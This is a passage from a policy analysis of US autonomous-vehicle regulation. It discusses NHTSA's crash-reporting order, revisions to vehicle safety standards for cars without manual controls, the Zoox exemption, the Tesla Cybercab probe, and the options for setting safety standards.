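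This project doesn't cover Level 2 systems, which is strange because NHTSA receives more reports of Level 2 crashes than of ADS ones. In March 2026, after investigating the two fatal BlueCruise crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that NHTSA write safety regulations for Level 2 systems. NHTSA hadn't responded by the summer, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

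### Making the General Order a regulation

NHTSA is also drafting a proposal to turn the General Order into a regulation (RIN 2127-AM63). It hadn't published the proposal as of July 31, 2026, and it is unconfirmed whether the agency has since. Unlike the order, a regulation wouldn't expire in April 2028.

In an earlier version of the plan, NHTSA said it would consider requiring companies to report more kinds of incidents, their fleet size and their vehicle miles, according to the law firm Honigman. The agency has since shortened the form and refused to add mileage to the order, so it may drop those ideas, although a new regulation could have a different focus.

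Of the proposals under consideration, this one is based most directly on experience with crash data. From June 2025 to July 2026, NHTSA's contact with companies under the current order contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. These results strongly support keeping the reports, but they don't show which fields were useful.

The gap between NHTSA's crash counts and the number of reports it expected needs some explanation before the agency estimates what a regulation would cost. From mid-June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged ADS crashes and 787 alleged Level 2 crashes. At that pace, it would receive reports of about 950 ADS crashes and 1,440 Level 2 crashes in a year. The agency's estimate for the 2026 renewal assumed 5,425 initial reports for ADS and 3,704 for Level 2. Growing fleets and duplicate reports could explain some of the gap,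 but they seem unlikely to account for a nearly sixfold difference for ADS.

### Standards written for human drivers

NHTSA's other proposals would change standards that assume someone is sitting behind a steering wheel. The table compares them with the two projects above.

| Rulemaking | Latest known step | Role of crash data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General Order as a regulation | Drafting, July 2026 | Based on experience with the reports |
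| ADS Performance Assessment | Advance notice planned for October 2026 | Could help choose scenarios and check results |
| Gear display (FMVSS 102) | Proposed March 16, 2026 | None; removes an obstacle |
| Defrosters and wipers (FMVSS 103 and 104) | Proposed March 16, 2026 | None; removes an obstacle |
| Tyre information label (FMVSS 110) | Proposed April 1, 2026 | None; removes an obstacle |
| Brakes (FMVSS 135) | Proposed June 26, 2026 | None; removes an obstacle |
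| Lighting (FMVSS 108) | Announced October 23, 2026 | None apparent; adapts the standard and adds specifications |

It is unconfirmed whether NHTSA has made any of these proposals final.

The gear display is the simplest case. Drivers need one because they might otherwise select the wrong gear and accelerate unexpectedly. In *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), NHTSA reasons that a car without manual controls has no driver to make that mistake. This argument doesn't require crash statistics, so the proposal isn't evidence that such cars are safe.

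The brake proposal would drop the requirement for a foot pedal in cars that people can't drive. The stopping-distance requirement would stay the same, but for these cars the measurement would start when the software sends the braking command rather than when a foot presses the pedal (Crowell & Moring, *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). A car could therefore pass the brake test even if its software would fail to detect an obstacle on the road. NHTSA acknowledges this and treats whether a car brakes at the right moment as a separate question about the automated driving system (ADS).

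The exceptions for gear displays, wipers and brake pedals apply to ADS vehicles without manual controls, so the automation level alone doesn't determine whether a vehicle qualifies. A Waymo Jaguar at Level 4 still has a steering wheel and pedals, so it must keep its gear display even when nobody is in the front seat.

NHTSA's lighting proposal includes cyan lights for automated vehicles. In *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, Carter (2026) argues that the changes especially suit Tesla, but they may suit Zoox too, since its vehicles also lack steering wheels. If the lights showed whether the ADS was on, they could help police officers like those in Texas, who often can't tell which system is driving.

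### Zoox and the Cybercab

Until NHTSA changes the standards, a company whose car doesn't meet them can apply for an exemption. Zoox applied in September 2025 for a vehicle with no manual controls and two rows of seats facing each other. NHTSA approved the application in July 2026, exempting the vehicle from parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, rear visibility and crash protection. The legal ground for the exemption was that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies (NHTSA).

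Zoox may now deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the next two years and charge for rides, if state and local authorities agree, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). It can't sell the vehicles to the public, and it must publish maps of where they operate and send NHTSA extra reports on crashes and on inappropriate stops in the road. NHTSA can change these conditions as the software develops, or withdraw the exemption.

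Morrison said the vehicle's systems exceed the equivalent requirements for an ordinary car, but that NHTSA still wanted to make sure the ADS would "operate appropriately". The extra reports serve that second purpose and give NHTSA information on non-crash events that the General Order doesn't provide. Waymo's cars also drive themselves, but Waymo doesn't have to file these reports because its cars meet the existing standards. How much NHTSA learns about a robotaxi's driving therefore depends partly on whether the vehicle has equipment the standards require, such as a brake pedal. If the agency rewrites the standards so that vehicles like Zoox's comply, it will lose its power to attach these conditions unless it first puts them in a regulation.

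Tesla has taken a different route with the Cybercab, certifying it as compliant and insisting that the federal rules on manual controls don't apply to it, according to *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (DaSilva, 2026). If Tesla is right, it has no annual limit on vehicles and doesn't have to file reports beyond those the General Order requires.

Tesla's reading has some support on the steering wheel but is harder to defend on the brake pedal. Morrison has said that the standards refer to a steering wheel indirectly but don't require one. NHTSA is proposing to remove the brake pedal requirement for cars like the Cybercab, which suggests that it thinks the requirement currently applies, and Zoox sought an exemption from the brake standard. NHTSA also said in September that the existing standards remain in force until it finishes revising them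 (Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026)).

The inquiry covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, and no published outcome could be confirmed by December 2026. Crash data can't settle whether the Cybercab meets the brake standard, because compliance doesn't depend on how often the vehicle crashes.

### The abandoned voluntary programme and the bills in Congress

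In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a voluntary review programme called AV STEP. Companies would have reported data and let independent assessors examine their safety processes, in exchange for possible exemptions from the FMVSS.

Phelps Dunbar's *NHTSA Proposes New Rule for Notice and Comment to Streamline Evaluation* describes the programme's two levels. Step 1 was for vehicles with trained staff who supervised continuously and could intervene, and Step 2 was for vehicles without them. This distinction would have recorded what the human was doing, which the General Order's prototype rule obscures.

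NHTSA withdrew the proposal on June 26, 2026. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation had warned that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits for most companies, and NHTSA concluded that few would join. The National Safety Council, a safety charity, wanted the programme to be mandatory. Low expected participation was a good reason to drop a voluntary programme. It would also have biased the data, because the companies with the worst records would have had the least reason to volunteer.

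Congress has considered three relevant bills, which Covington describes as they stood in mid-2026.

- The SELF DRIVE Act would direct NHTSA to write safety regulations specifically for automated vehicles and would allow developers to remove manual controls.
- The BUILD America 250 Act would set federal safety requirements for automated commercial vehicles such as trucks, including incident reports from their operators. A different agency, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, would be in charge and could override some state rules. A House committee approved the bill in late May.
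- The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act would make NHTSA review the FMVSS every four years and decide exemption requests within one year. Zoox's took about ten months.

Whether any of these bills had passed by December 2026 is unconfirmed. Bills that haven't become law lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Standards now, standards later or safety cases

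One argument for setting standards soon is that the law already requires some behaviour, such as stopping for a school bus, so NHTSA doesn't need a crash rate to justify testing it. The National Safety Council also objected to "unproven" technology operating on public roads where conditions are unpredictable, and the fleets are growing quickly. The main danger of acting early is that NHTSA gets a standard wrong. Once a federal standard is in force, a state can't keep a different one for the same aspect of performance, so a weak federal test could displace a stricter state rule.

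The case for waiting is that there is little evidence. The 517 ADS crashes reported in the second half of 2025 involved many companies and situations, and probably only a handful resembled any one scenario. A threshold based on so few would be close to a guess. But waiting won't be enough if the reports still lack mileage and the specific automation level. Ten more years of such reports would add many crashes but leave the same questions unanswered.

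A third option is to require each company to make a safety case. The UN regulation relies on this approach, and the United States voted for the parallel global text in June 2026. A safety case can cover hazards that nobody has written a test for, which is useful for software that encounters new situations every day. But it fits American law badly, because someone has to judge whether the case is convincing, while an FMVSS has to be objective and manufacturers certify their own compliance. AV STEP's independent assessors could have made that judgment, but commenters disagreed about them too. NHTSA hasn't given specific plans for adopting the UN text.

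Each approach would need different data.

| Field | Standards now | Standards once data mature | Company safety cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specific automation level | To decide whether to test the driving, the takeover request or the driver monitoring | To calculate separate crash rates | To check what the company assumes a human will do |
| Mileage | To check afterwards whether the standard worked | Before writing the standard, by level and location | To compare actual failures with the company's predictions |
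| Operational design domain | To choose test conditions the car is built for | To compare similar driving | To check whether the car stayed within its limits |
| Events without a crash | To identify missing skills | To measure failures too rare to show up as crashes | To find hazards the company overlooked |

A company might argue in its safety case that its cars will wrongly enter an emergency scene less than once in ten million miles. If they do so five times in the first ten million miles, the argument needs revising, even if nobody was hurt. NHTSA would need mileage data and reports of non-crash events to detect the discrepancy.

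NHTSA could combine approaches. It could write narrow tests soon for school buses and emergency scenes, where the right behaviour is fairly clear, and collect mileage from ADS fleets before setting thresholds for harder cases such as merging into heavy traffic. All three approaches would use the specific automation level, so NHTSA could add a field for it before choosing among them.
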